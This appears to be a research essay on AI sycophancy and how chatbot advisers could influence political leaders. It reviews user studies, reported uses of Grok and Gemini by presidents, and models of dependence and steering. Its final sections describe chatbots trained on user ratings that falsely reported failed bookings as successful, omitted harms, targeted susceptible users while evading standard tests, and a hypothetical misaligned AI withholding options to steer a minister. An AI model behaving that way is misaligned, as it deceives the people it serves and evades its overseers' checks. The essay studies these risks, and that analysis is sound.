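The evidence suggests that people want about as much agreement from AI as they already get. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, users rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, although that difference could be chance. If people instead wanted ever more agreement, companies would have a reason to supply it, and a leader might drift towards the most agreeable system available.

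These differences are tiny, and model quality mattered more. Half the chats ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2. Users rated the newer model 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable, and were over 5 percentage points more likely to want to use it again. Users were also more interested in talking to an AI about complex problems, and about problems with a correct answer, than about moral ones.

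But people don't seem to want much less agreement either. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary model with objective, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions of it. The ordinary model averaged 4.26 for trust and 4.41 for satisfaction, the highest of the four on both, while the objective version averaged 3.73 and 3.76. The ordinary model was already quite sycophantic in the paper's own tests. Participants also found the objective version less respectful, so they may have disliked its manner as well as its disagreement, but they didn't cut their conversations with it short.

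A company that follows its users' preferences would therefore have little reason to make its models more sycophantic, and some reason not to make them less so. Similarly, a minister choosing between systems might reject an obviously sycophantic one but still prefer a moderately agreeable system to a blunt one.

### Flattery that people notice and agreement that they miss

An early experiment found that sycophancy reduced trust. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with their answers. Participants had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could choose whether to use it for the other two. In the standard group, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group.

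Carro acknowledges that the sycophancy was highly exaggerated. A chatbot that repeats a user's guess about Napoleon is also useless to someone who wants the answer, whereas a person in a quarrel may want agreement for its own sake. Carro concludes that people distrusted the agreement itself, whether or not they learned that the answers were wrong. The evidence is mixed. Trust ratings fell significantly only among participants who saw the correct answers. But of the 16 who followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout without seeing the correct answers, 15 said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and most blamed its habit of agreeing.

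Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested agreement separately from flattery. They had 224 people each discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots. Two chatbots shifted their position to match the user's, and the other two kept to a balanced view. Within each pair, one complimented the user and the other stayed neutral in tone. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

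| Tone | Shifted to the user's view | Kept a balanced view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants found the complimentary chatbot less authentic when it agreed with them, and the neutral one more authentic. Trust followed the same pattern in Sun and Wang's analysis, although the differences in authenticity were modest. One participant compared the complimentary, agreeing chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Another, a 26-year-old man, noticed that his chatbot seemed to agree with him and concluded that he was making good points. A reasonable leader might also take an AI's agreement as evidence of their own good judgment.

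People weren't good at noticing when a chatbot changed its position to suit them. When asked how far it had done so, they gave an average answer of 4.6 out of 7 for the chatbots that had and 4.0 for those that hadn't. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that agreement in a neutral tone is much harder to detect. A developer who removed the compliments and left the agreement could therefore make a system seem more credible to a leader without making it more accurate.

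Users may also fail to notice when an AI's agreement harms them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning tried to fix two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. The chatbots were designed to differ only when a student had a mistaken idea about the fault, which one chatbot would confirm and the other would correct.

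The students' programs improved significantly only with the correcting chatbot. With the confirming one, students relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions, compared with 3% with the other. Yet they rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. The sample was small, and Bo and colleagues built the confirming chatbot to confirm mistakes far more consistently than a normal product would. Still, these students used both chatbots within one session and could see how well their programs ran. A minister who uses only one system, and waits years to learn whether a policy worked, is less likely to notice that the system is confirming mistakes.

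### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of control group. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's choices were 0.18 standard deviations further apart with the more sycophantic of two chatbots than with the other. That comparison alone would have seemed to support the experts' prediction, but comparison with people who had no chat showed that neither chatbot made choices more extreme. Cheng and colleagues show that a sycophantic AI leaves people more convinced than a critical AI does. It is still an open question whether it leaves them more convinced than no AI would, because the people who rated their conduct at 5.2 after a sycophantic chat might have given the same rating without one.

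The subject matters too, but Conlon and Schwardmann found similar effects on moral and practical subjects, so that distinction does not explain the difference. They suggest that sycophancy may have a larger effect where a person's identity or ego is involved. Another difference is that people in the quarrels had already acted and were judging themselves, whereas people in the decision tasks had only just formed a leaning and had little reason to defend it. If this is what matters, agreement might affect the defence minister least when she faces a new question about a frigate and most when she asks about a merger she has already announced.

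Politics tests the first idea, because many people identify with their political views. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, Rathje and colleagues (2025) had people discuss four highly polarised issues with chatbots. Standard models did not change their attitudes, but models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. The paper's title, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, is stronger than that summary. So even when a subject is tied to people's identity, an ordinary chatbot may not make their views more extreme. Sun and Wang likewise found that most people's opinions of driverless cars hardly changed, whichever chatbot they had talked to.

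Confidence is easier to raise, as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* showed with a number-guessing game. Players had a wrong guess, and the chatbot reinforced it by supplying examples that fit. In the decision tasks, the chatbot often mentioned a point for the other side. A minister might therefore get more from a system that supports her plan and adds one serious objection than from one that only supplies good precedents.

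The experiments also measured different things. Trust, reliance and influence often go together, but people can rely on an adviser they distrust, as some of Carro's participants did. They can also be persuaded by one, as participants were when they thought an AI had written the reply. The students trusted the harmful adviser no more than the helpful one but still did worse with it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked about usefulness, enjoyment and whether people wanted the same chatbot again, but not about trust. Their result is therefore strong evidence about people's choices but provides little evidence about credibility.

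### From volunteers to leaders

None of these experiments set out to recruit leaders. Most participants were people who answer online surveys for a few dollars, and some were students. They may be easier to influence than a minister, who has spent her career among people who want something from her, or harder, because they are not used to others agreeing with them. Experience with AI seems to offer some protection. In the study by Conlon and Schwardmann, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than those who used it less.

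The sessions gave people little time to build trust in a chatbot or discover that it always agrees. The decision chats lasted about three minutes, the discussions of quarrels ran to eight rounds, and Carro's whole task took less than half an hour. A few studies last longer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people talked to an assigned AI every other day for three weeks, but that study concerns personal relationships.

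The stakes were also low. A wrong answer might cost a participant a $3 bonus. A minister deciding about a frigate has far more reason to check the advice, but she also has less time and more to lose by admitting a mistake. Higher stakes could therefore make her more careful before a decision and more eager for agreement afterward.

Participants also had no rival advisers. Carro forbade them to consult other people or search the web, and in the other experiments nobody argued against the chatbot. A leader's staff can contradict an agreeable system, which might expose its flattery. But contradicting it might also make the staff look obstructive by comparison, just as participants found the objective version in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* less respectful.

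None of these experiments tested whether trust carries over from questions people can judge to questions they can't. The minister's story depends on this step, from procurement to the frigate. Carro came closest by letting people decide after the first question whether to keep using a chatbot, and found that obvious sycophancy put many of them off. But on the later questions the chatbot kept agreeing with people's guesses, and it never gave them its own advice on something they had no opinion about.

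## Do leaders already take advice from AI, and are they coming to depend on it?

Some leaders already consult AI systems, and one president reportedly asked a chatbot about capturing a foreign ruler a few weeks before ordering the capture. Nobody has shown that any leader depends on such a system. Most of what the public knows comes from leaders' remarks, officials who talked to reporters, and embarrassing mistakes. These sources can show that a leader asked a question, but they seldom show how often leaders ask or what they would have decided without AI.

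### What politicians use it for

A politician might use an AI system to draft a text, look something up or help judge a decision. Staff do most of the drafting. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US Congress, defended her staff's use of AI after a summary accompanying a defence bill amendment included text generated by Anthropic's Claude, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*. The same article reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville uses ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes. Neither counts as a leader here, because a member of Congress cannot bind the state alone.

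In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT records from Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts to appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. These questions are closer to research than to requests for help with government decisions.

Ulf Kristersson came closer to asking for judgement. As Sweden's prime minister, he told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a "second opinion", such as asking what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Asking for the opposite view invites disagreement, and a system inclined to please him would probably supply the objections he requested. The phrase "second opinion" also implies that he gets a first opinion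 from someone else.

Lee Jae Myung, now president of South Korea, once said that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. Of these remarks, his comes closest to describing AI that has displaced human advisers, although it concerned research and he was not yet president.

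Other leaders say less about how they use AI. In September 2026, a reporter on Air Force One asked Donald Trump whether he had ever used it. He said that he did, but when asked what for, he answered, "I don't wanna tell you that," according to The New Republic's *Trump Refuses to Say What Exactly He’s Using AI For*.

### What Trump asked Grok

About ten days later, *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a profile in TIME magazine, described a previously undisclosed meeting in December 2025 between Trump and Elon Musk, whose company develops the chatbot Grok. According to the profile, Trump spent hours in the Oval Office asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. He was ordering missile strikes at the time on Venezuelan boats that he accused of smuggling drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. *How Trump Uses AI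 Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces the passage.

According to an unnamed official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and celebrations followed. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

There is little evidence that Grok's answer led to the operation, even though the answer came first. El Español's *Trump preguntó a Grok, la IA de Musk, un mes antes* (2026) points out that TIME did not report that Grok recommended the capture. Preparations were also already far advanced. In June 2025 Trump had watched special forces exercises that El Español describes as training for an assault on Maduro's bunker. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026) reports that by 15 October he had publicly confirmed authorising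 covert CIA operations in Venezuela, though he would not say whether they aimed to overthrow Maduro. According to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats*, the December meeting took place during a period of high tension that included a maritime blockade and Washington's designation of Maduro's government as a terrorist organisation.

Asking how people would react to a capture also suggests that the asker was already considering one. Still, if Trump's last reservation was that Venezuelans would resist, a reassuring answer might have removed it. But no public evidence shows what he doubted in December, or whether his intelligence agencies had already told him the same thing.

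It is also unclear whether the answer was sycophantic. Agreement is sycophantic only when the evidence does not warrant it, and this forecast was at least partly right. It was also an incomplete guide to action, since people can celebrate a ruler's fall and still suffer from what comes next. It is not known whether Grok mentioned this. Grok had more room to flatter him in the hours of questions about his presidency and legacy, but the published accounts do not include its answers.

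The reported change in Trump's opinion is most relevant to how AI systems could gain influence, because he seems to have thought more highly of Grok after events appeared to prove it right on a matter of war. One such success should not count for much. Even a poor system could have predicted celebrations by drawing on reports that Maduro was unpopular. Suppose a poor system had an 80% chance of making that prediction and an accurate one had a 95% chance. Someone who thought Grok was equally likely to be either kind should then raise the chance that it was accurate from 50% to only about 54%.

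It is also hard to tell whether Grok impressed Trump by being accurate or by agreeing with him. Its forecast was apparently accurate, but if Trump already favoured the operation, he would also have welcomed the forecast for supporting it. Both would then have raised his opinion of Grok, and he would have had no reason to separate them. The evidence for his opinion is second-hand. "Ingenious" may have been a settled view or a passing compliment, and nobody has reported that it led him to consult Grok about a later decision.

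### The dispute over the records

A log of the session would settle some of these questions. On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, wrote to Trump to demand that he preserve one (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They argue that under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the United States owns the questions Trump and his staff ask chatbots as part of their official duties, along with the answers. They name Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

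The House Democrats also asked for a closed briefing by 11 November. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, describes the request as part of an inquiry into whether Grok has influenced White House policy. It covers Trump's own use of chatbots, including in front of outsiders such as Musk. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*, the lawmakers want to know whether the companies can keep, read or train models on the prompts.

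In their letter, Raskin and Garcia describe the Venezuela episode in stronger terms than the reporting supports. They write that Trump consulted Grok but not Congress, and they cite a TechCrunch article whose headline says Grok "reportedly encouraged" him to capture Maduro. A forecast that people would celebrate may be encouraging without being a recommendation. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

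A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. That assurance is weaker than it sounds, because the administration disputes what the law requires. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional (House Democrats' Litigation Task Force, *House Democrats Litigation Task Force Submits Amicus Brief*). District Judge John Bates ruled against the administration (KJZZ, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*, 2026). The Justice Department then asked an appeals court to vacate the order requiring compliance with the Act (Foretek, *DOJ Says Records Act Chills 'Candid' White House Advice*, 2026).

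The administration argues partly that the law could deter advisers from speaking honestly to the president. This has some force for human advisers, who may soften their advice if they expect strangers to read it. It has less for a chatbot, which has no career to protect, although a president might ask it less if he expected historians to read his questions. Appeal judges pressed the administration's lawyer hard at a hearing on 16 October (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*).

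Democrats will gain subpoena power when they take control of Congress on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). But a subpoena can only recover records that somebody kept, and the White House may never have had a copy of the session if it ran on Musk's own account or device.

### President Lee's answer from Gemini

In October 2026 President Lee faced criticism over a plan to have the heads of two investigative agencies attend a Cabinet meeting, which opponents said could undermine the agencies' independence. Lee posted on X that he had checked with Google's Gemini, and he shared an answer that supported his position. Opposition politicians then attacked him for relying on a chatbot in a legal and constitutional dispute. His office replied that he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions.

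Na Kyung-won, a member of parliament for the main opposition party, also asked Gemini about the issue. According to The Korea Times, she received a warning that using the president's supervisory authority to justify the officials' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get a favourable answer.

The charge is plausible, since AI systems often support whichever side of a conflict the user describes. But the two answers could differ for other reasons. A president may have the legal power to invite an agency head and still endanger the agency's independence by using it, so a question about the law and a question about neutrality could get different answers that are both correct. The researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler have also pointed out that chatbots give different answers to identical questions. To tell these explanations apart,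 someone would have to put both politicians' exact questions to the same version of Gemini many times.

Lee's case is weak evidence that AI steers leaders. He had already taken a position, and his office says he used Gemini only to check it. He then used the answer to try to persuade other people, much as a boss might want staff to agree visibly so that he looks right. It did not persuade his critics, which suggests that displaying a chatbot's support can hurt a leader.

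This gives leaders a reason to keep their use of AI private. The politicians who talk openly about chatbots may therefore be unrepresentative, and a leader who relies on one for important judgements would have the strongest reason to hide it. But some politicians may exaggerate their use to seem modern.

### AI in ministries and armed forces

Leaders who never use a chatbot may still get advice from one, because governments now supply chatbots to the officials who write their briefings. The Pentagon launched a platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its roughly three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. FedScoop reported that Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, had already announced a $200 million Defense Department contract and said that every federal department, agency and office could use its tools. In June 2026, the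 Pentagon's head of AI said that the department had used a government version of Grok in the war with Iran to help deploy forces and select targets, according to El Español.

Civilian departments use Grok as well. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the Treasury, the health department and the government's personnel office use it to varying degrees, and that the agriculture department is sponsoring its application for a high-level security authorisation. The article adds that workers elsewhere have been harder to win over. A contract shows that officials can use a system, but not that they do, let alone that a minister acts on its output.

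Raskin and Garcia cite a case in which a chatbot's error nearly caused an international crisis. According to the CNN reporting they summarise, the American military received an intelligence report in 2026 alleging that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

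Nothing in this account suggests that the chatbot was telling anyone what they wanted to hear, so it illustrates error more than sycophancy. But it also shows how a chatbot's output can reach a leader through an intelligence report. The people who prepared to intercept the ship were acting on such a report, and may not have known that it relied on a chatbot. The output now carried the credibility of the analyst and the agency. In the example of the strait, the minister could discount her own assistant's claim about the neighbouring navy, but she would be less likely to discount the same sentence in an intelligence briefing. In the Chinese case, though, the organisation's checks caught the mistake before anyone boarded the ship.

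Those checks can fail. Raskin and Garcia also cite a Bloomberg report that "overreliance" on AI contributed to an American strike on an Iranian school, which by their count killed at least 123 children. Neither this report nor the one about the ship shows that Grok played any part. Both concern military staff and their systems, not a head of government who trusts an adviser.

### How use could turn into dependence

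A leader depends on an AI system when going back to human staff would be difficult, so a minister who asks it ten questions a day does not depend on it if she could go back to her staff tomorrow. Nobody has documented such dependence in a leader, but it could develop in several ways.

The most obvious is that she and her human advisers lose touch. She asks the system because it answers within a minute, so her staff hear less about what she is considering. Their advice then fits her concerns less well, which gives her another reason not to ask them. The best of them may leave for jobs where people listen to their advice. By the night of the collision in the strait, she might have a full staff but nobody who knows her thinking well enough to help before morning.

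Oberman's simple model of advice shows why this matters even if the system itself does not change. In that model, each message raises reliance at a rate η, and reliance fades at a rate δ. Over a long period it settles at the level where the two effects balance:

ε* = η / (η + δ).

If η and δ are both 0.05, the minister ends up following the system half the time. Suppose the fading comes mainly from meetings in which staff make her argue for her own view. If fewer meetings cut δ to a quarter of its earlier value, her reliance rises to 80%, even though each message is no more persuasive. These numbers are invented, and real staff would resist because their careers depend on access to her. Many governments also require their signatures on important papers, which would help them do so.

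A minister could also lose practice at making decisions. If she approves a recommendation that later fails, she learns less about her own reasoning than if she had weighed the plan herself, because she never worked out the arguments against it. After a few years she might struggle both to judge the system's advice and to manage without it. This danger is probably smaller for someone with decades of experience than for a politician who has used AI since entering office. A system that explained its reasoning and raised objections might instead improve her judgement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot made people's answers more accurate, though the experiment did not test how well they did afterwards without it.

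Summaries can make a minister dependent on an AI system even if they contain no advice. Suppose twenty reports reach the ministry overnight, six of which warn against her policy, and the system picks five for her to read. A random choice would leave out every warning about 13% of the time, so one summary without a warning would not prove that the system was filtering them out. A long run of such summaries would be suspicious, but only if she knew how many warnings had come in. To find out, she would have to read the reports or ask somebody who had, which is the work the summary was meant to spare her. Human private secretaries have always had this power, but colleagues can see what they leave out and complain about it, which is not the case with an AI system.

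Stored personal context makes it harder for a leader to switch to another adviser or system. After a year, an AI system may hold a record of the minister's earlier decisions, her quarrels with the finance ministry and how she likes problems set out. A new adviser would need months to learn this, and a rival system would start with none of it. The record may also make the system more agreeable, as user profiles did with some models in the study by Jain and colleagues. Much of the record may be held by a company that can alter or withdraw the model. An update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 could suddenly change how the system she relies on most behaves.

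Finally, a leader may have little choice but to use AI if her rivals do. If the finance ministry can use it to produce a detailed rebuttal in an hour, a defence minister whose staff take a week will lose arguments she ought to win. The pressure would be greater between states in a crisis, when each side fears that the other will move first. Every leader might prefer a slower pace but be unwilling to slow down alone. The dispute in Seoul was a mild version of this, with a member of the opposition using the president's own choice of chatbot to answer him. But competition can also limit dependence. Na's question brought out a consideration that Lee's published answer had not settled, and a leader who expects opponents to check an AI's advice has a reason to check it first.

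### What happens to users over several weeks

No published study measures dependence among leaders. The longest studies follow ordinary users for a few weeks and mostly concern feelings and relationships. They can show whether people become attached to a chatbot, which is different from being unable to make a decision without it.

The largest controlled trial came from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, socialise less and depend on it more emotionally.

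The trial did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so it cannot show that heavy use caused the dependence. Lonely people may have talked to it more. Every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who didn't. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence, so a minister who keeps to official business would not necessarily be safer than someone who confides in the system. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent on it.

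Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The risk was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. It was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of these, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

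A rate of one in a thousand is low for any single conversation, but at that rate a minister who held ten conversations a day would have three or four such conversations a year. The rate may not apply to her, because her questions differ from those of ordinary users. The study also measured the potential for harm in a conversation rather than what the person later did. It found that the riskier conversations became more common over time and that users rated them more highly than others. If leaders react the same way, they will be most satisfied with some of the conversations that most weaken their judgement.

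The closest evidence on human advisers comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which includes a three-week study. It found this effect on interactions with friends and family. The effect may not extend to a minister's staff, because they are paid to disagree with her when necessary and she may expect their company to be tiring. But if a few weeks with an agreeable system can make friends seem like an effort, a year with one could plausibly make policy meetings feel worse to her, and she is free to cancel them.

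## How could an adviser that says what leaders want to hear change what they do?

An adviser that says what leaders want to hear can influence decisions they have not made or have only partly made, though it won't change decisions they have already made if it always agrees with them. When a leader is undecided, the adviser has no settled opinion to repeat, so even an agreeable system has to supply something of its own. Whether this steers the leader depends on what the leader would have done without it and on where the direction came from.

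### When the leader has no view

On the night of the collision, the minister has no opinion about the frigate for the system to echo. She would still have done something without it, such as ringing her naval chief or waiting for daylight. Suppose that 100 ministers face such a night and that 50 of them would send a frigate if they had no AI system. The system recommends sending it 70% of the time, and ministers follow the system 80% of the time. The number who send a frigate is then

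0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66.

Sixteen more frigates sail, although every minister who had an opinion kept it. This is steering, because the extra decisions go in the direction the system favours. If the system had recommended each course half the time, it could have changed many individual decisions without favouring either course.

A sycophantic system may not treat the question as open, though. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok adapt to political views that users never state. Language models played users with different politics and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. The news sources they recommended and the confidence they expressed in the same facts also varied with the user.

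If the minister's system has inferred from a year of conversations that she likes firm answers, it may recommend the frigate for that reason. That inference might be out of date, or it might be right about her temperament without predicting what she would choose tonight. A mistake about her wishes would then influence her decision, even though the system was only trying to match them.

### When she sets the goal and the system supplies the means

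A system can most easily influence a leader while agreeing with her when the agreement and the influence concern different things. Suppose the minister wants to stop foreign trawlers from fishing in the strait. The system praises the aim and offers three plans: more patrols, a wider exclusion zone and a naval exercise. Her staff would have added a fishing agreement with the neighbouring state, and she would have chosen it. The system has agreed with everything she said and still changed her decision. This is steering too, though it would not be if she would have rejected a fishing agreement anyway.

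Ordinary users already let AI work out how to do what they want. In the conversations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed, Claude wrote scripts and step-by-step plans for job applications, legal documents and personal messages, and users accepted them with little thought. In about 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

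Those users could tell that something was wrong because they knew how they normally sounded. A minister might likewise notice that a speech does not sound like her. She is much less likely to notice that an option is missing from a list, because nothing on the page is false and every plan listed serves the goal she chose.

### When endorsement settles the matter

Suppose the minister is 60% sure that merging the procurement offices is a good idea, but will not do anything this disruptive unless she is at least 75% sure. The system endorses the merger, her confidence rises to 80%, and she goes ahead with a plan she would otherwise not have carried out. An agreeable adviser can in this way make a leader bolder about whatever she already favors. This changes the outcome, but it is not steering, because the idea was hers.

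*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that people may hold a belief more or less strongly after an AI's answer without changing sides. Studies that record only which side people take would miss this change. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more certain after talking to a chatbot, but they all had to make a decision, so the experiment could not show whether extra certainty leads people to act when they would otherwise have waited.

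Real conversations provide some evidence that a chatbot's agreement can change what people do. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users seemed to adopt false beliefs that Claude had validated, and then acted on them by sending confrontational messages, ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Nobody knows what these people would have done without the chatbot, and some may have been close to acting already. Their beliefs, such as that the police were secretly watching them, are also very different from a leader's belief that a procurement plan is sound.

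A system that only endorses a leader's ideas still steers her if it endorses some kinds more often than others. Suppose a minister has 50 ideas in a year that favour force and 50 that favour restraint, and acts only on those the system endorses. If it endorses 90% of the forceful ideas and 60% of the restrained ones, she will act on 45 forceful ideas and 30 restrained ones, so she will use force 50% more often than restraint. All 75 decisions began as her own ideas, so anyone who searched the records for proposals from the system would find none.

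### How a slant can survive agreement

The preference for force in that example is invented, but models do have leanings. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish test in which models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen took positions on statements from election questionnaires, without any background about a user to adapt to. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were biased and unsuitable for political advice. Hindi's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis in which many models also showed clear leanings. ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides.

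An experienced politician would probably notice if a system argued against her views on taxes, and might stop using it. She would find it harder to spot a slant on a question she has never considered, such as how quickly to escalate a naval dispute. When such a slant changes her decision, it is unintended steering.

The dispute is over whether sycophancy would cancel these leanings. In spring 2026 the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued that chatbots will nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate views that are closer to those of experts. UnHerd (2026) published a critique by the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch, which explains how Burn-Murdoch reached this result. He had language models play users, gave half of them opinions based on survey data, and let them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then estimated each user's new opinion as

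0.8u + 0.2m,

where u is the opinion the user started with and m is the chatbot's position. The direction of the change therefore came from the chatbots' answers, but its size came from an assumption, and no real person changed their mind.

Burn-Murdoch justified the 20% weight by citing a large study of AI persuasion by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, published in *Science* in December 2025. Rosen-Birch objects that the study tested models instructed to persuade people, using various strategies, and does not support a 20% shift in ordinary conversations. He also argues that chatbots that tell people what they want to hear will not bring their opinions together. *AI Pandering* seems to support him on this. Its users were also simulated, but that matters less because it measured how chatbots behave, not whether they persuade anyone.

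Both could be partly right. Let a be the position a chatbot would take with a neutral user, and let s be how far it moves from there towards the user it is talking to, so that s is 0 if it does not move and 1 if it agrees completely. If the user gives its answer a weight of w, one conversation changes her opinion by

w(1 − s)(a − u).

With the Financial Times weight of 0.2, a chatbot that moves 80% of the way to the user's view still moves her 4% of the way to its own. If nothing pulled her back, fifty such conversations would move her 87% of the way. Few leaders discuss one issue fifty times, and colleagues and opponents would pull them back, but the chatbot would still have some influence unless it agreed with them completely.

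The weight (w) that a leader gives a chatbot's advice may also depend on how much the chatbot agrees with her (s). If w rises in proportion to s, her opinion moves in proportion to s(1 − s), which is greatest when the chatbot goes halfway toward her view. More agreement makes her give the advice more weight, but it also brings the advice closer to what she already thinks. Nobody has measured this relationship. People sometimes trust a chatbot less once its agreement becomes obvious, and in that case the chatbot would have the most influence by agreeing less than halfway.

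### When trust passes to a different system

A minister who trusts an AI adviser may keep trusting it after an update changes the advice it gives. Suppose the version she has used for a year gave sound advice on naval matters, and an update makes it more likely to recommend force. Its name, manner and memory of her stay the same. When her naval chief retires, she knows she has to judge the replacement afresh, but she may not realize that the AI has changed.

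An updated version of an adviser is steering a leader once it moves her decisions in its own direction. The old version may never have flattered her or had any slant, in which case an inspection of its record would find nothing wrong. If each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious slant, the chance that at least one of ten updates will introduce one is about 40%.

OpenAI judged the trial of its April 2025 GPT-4o update by aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These would not have shown whether the new version gave defence ministers different advice about frigates.

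A developer, or an intruder who broke into the system, could also change its instructions on purpose. The adviser would then shift the minister's decisions, so this is also steering, although a person would intend it. That person would quickly gain the trust that a human agent might need years to earn.

A misaligned AI could use any of these routes deliberately. It might save its influence for an important question, as the enemy does in Sobel's theory, or leave the fishing agreement off the list because it wanted a confrontation.

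### Training that rewards changing the user

In all these routes, the slant could be an accident of training, unrelated to pleasing anyone. But training a system to win approval can itself lead it to steer users. The system can earn better ratings by giving answers the user likes more, or by changing what she does in a way that makes her more inclined to rate it well.

Suppose the minister is undecided about buying a fleet of drones. If she buys them, the launch goes well and she rates the next month's conversations 8 out of 10; otherwise, she rates them 5. After balanced advice, she buys the drones 20% of the time, so the average rating is 5.6. After advice that leaves out the maintenance costs, she buys them 70% of the time, and the average rises to 7.1. Training would favour the advice that leaves out the costs, even though she had no leaning for the system to flatter and nobody at the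 company wanted her to buy drones.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a chatbot trained to get good ratings can change what simulated users do. They trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from these users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead.

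In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the failure. It learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but discouraged users from making them instead, which was harder to detect.

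Williams and colleagues set up therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from details about their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Ministers and presidents make up far less than 2% of users, so a company that looks only at average behaviour could easily miss a pattern that affects them.

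These experiments are now dated, and their conditions favoured the effect. The models were small, other models simulated the users, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the smoking scenario unrealistic. They also tried training for approval over as many as ten exchanges, which might have taught a chatbot to influence people more gradually. That training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training over one or two exchanges.

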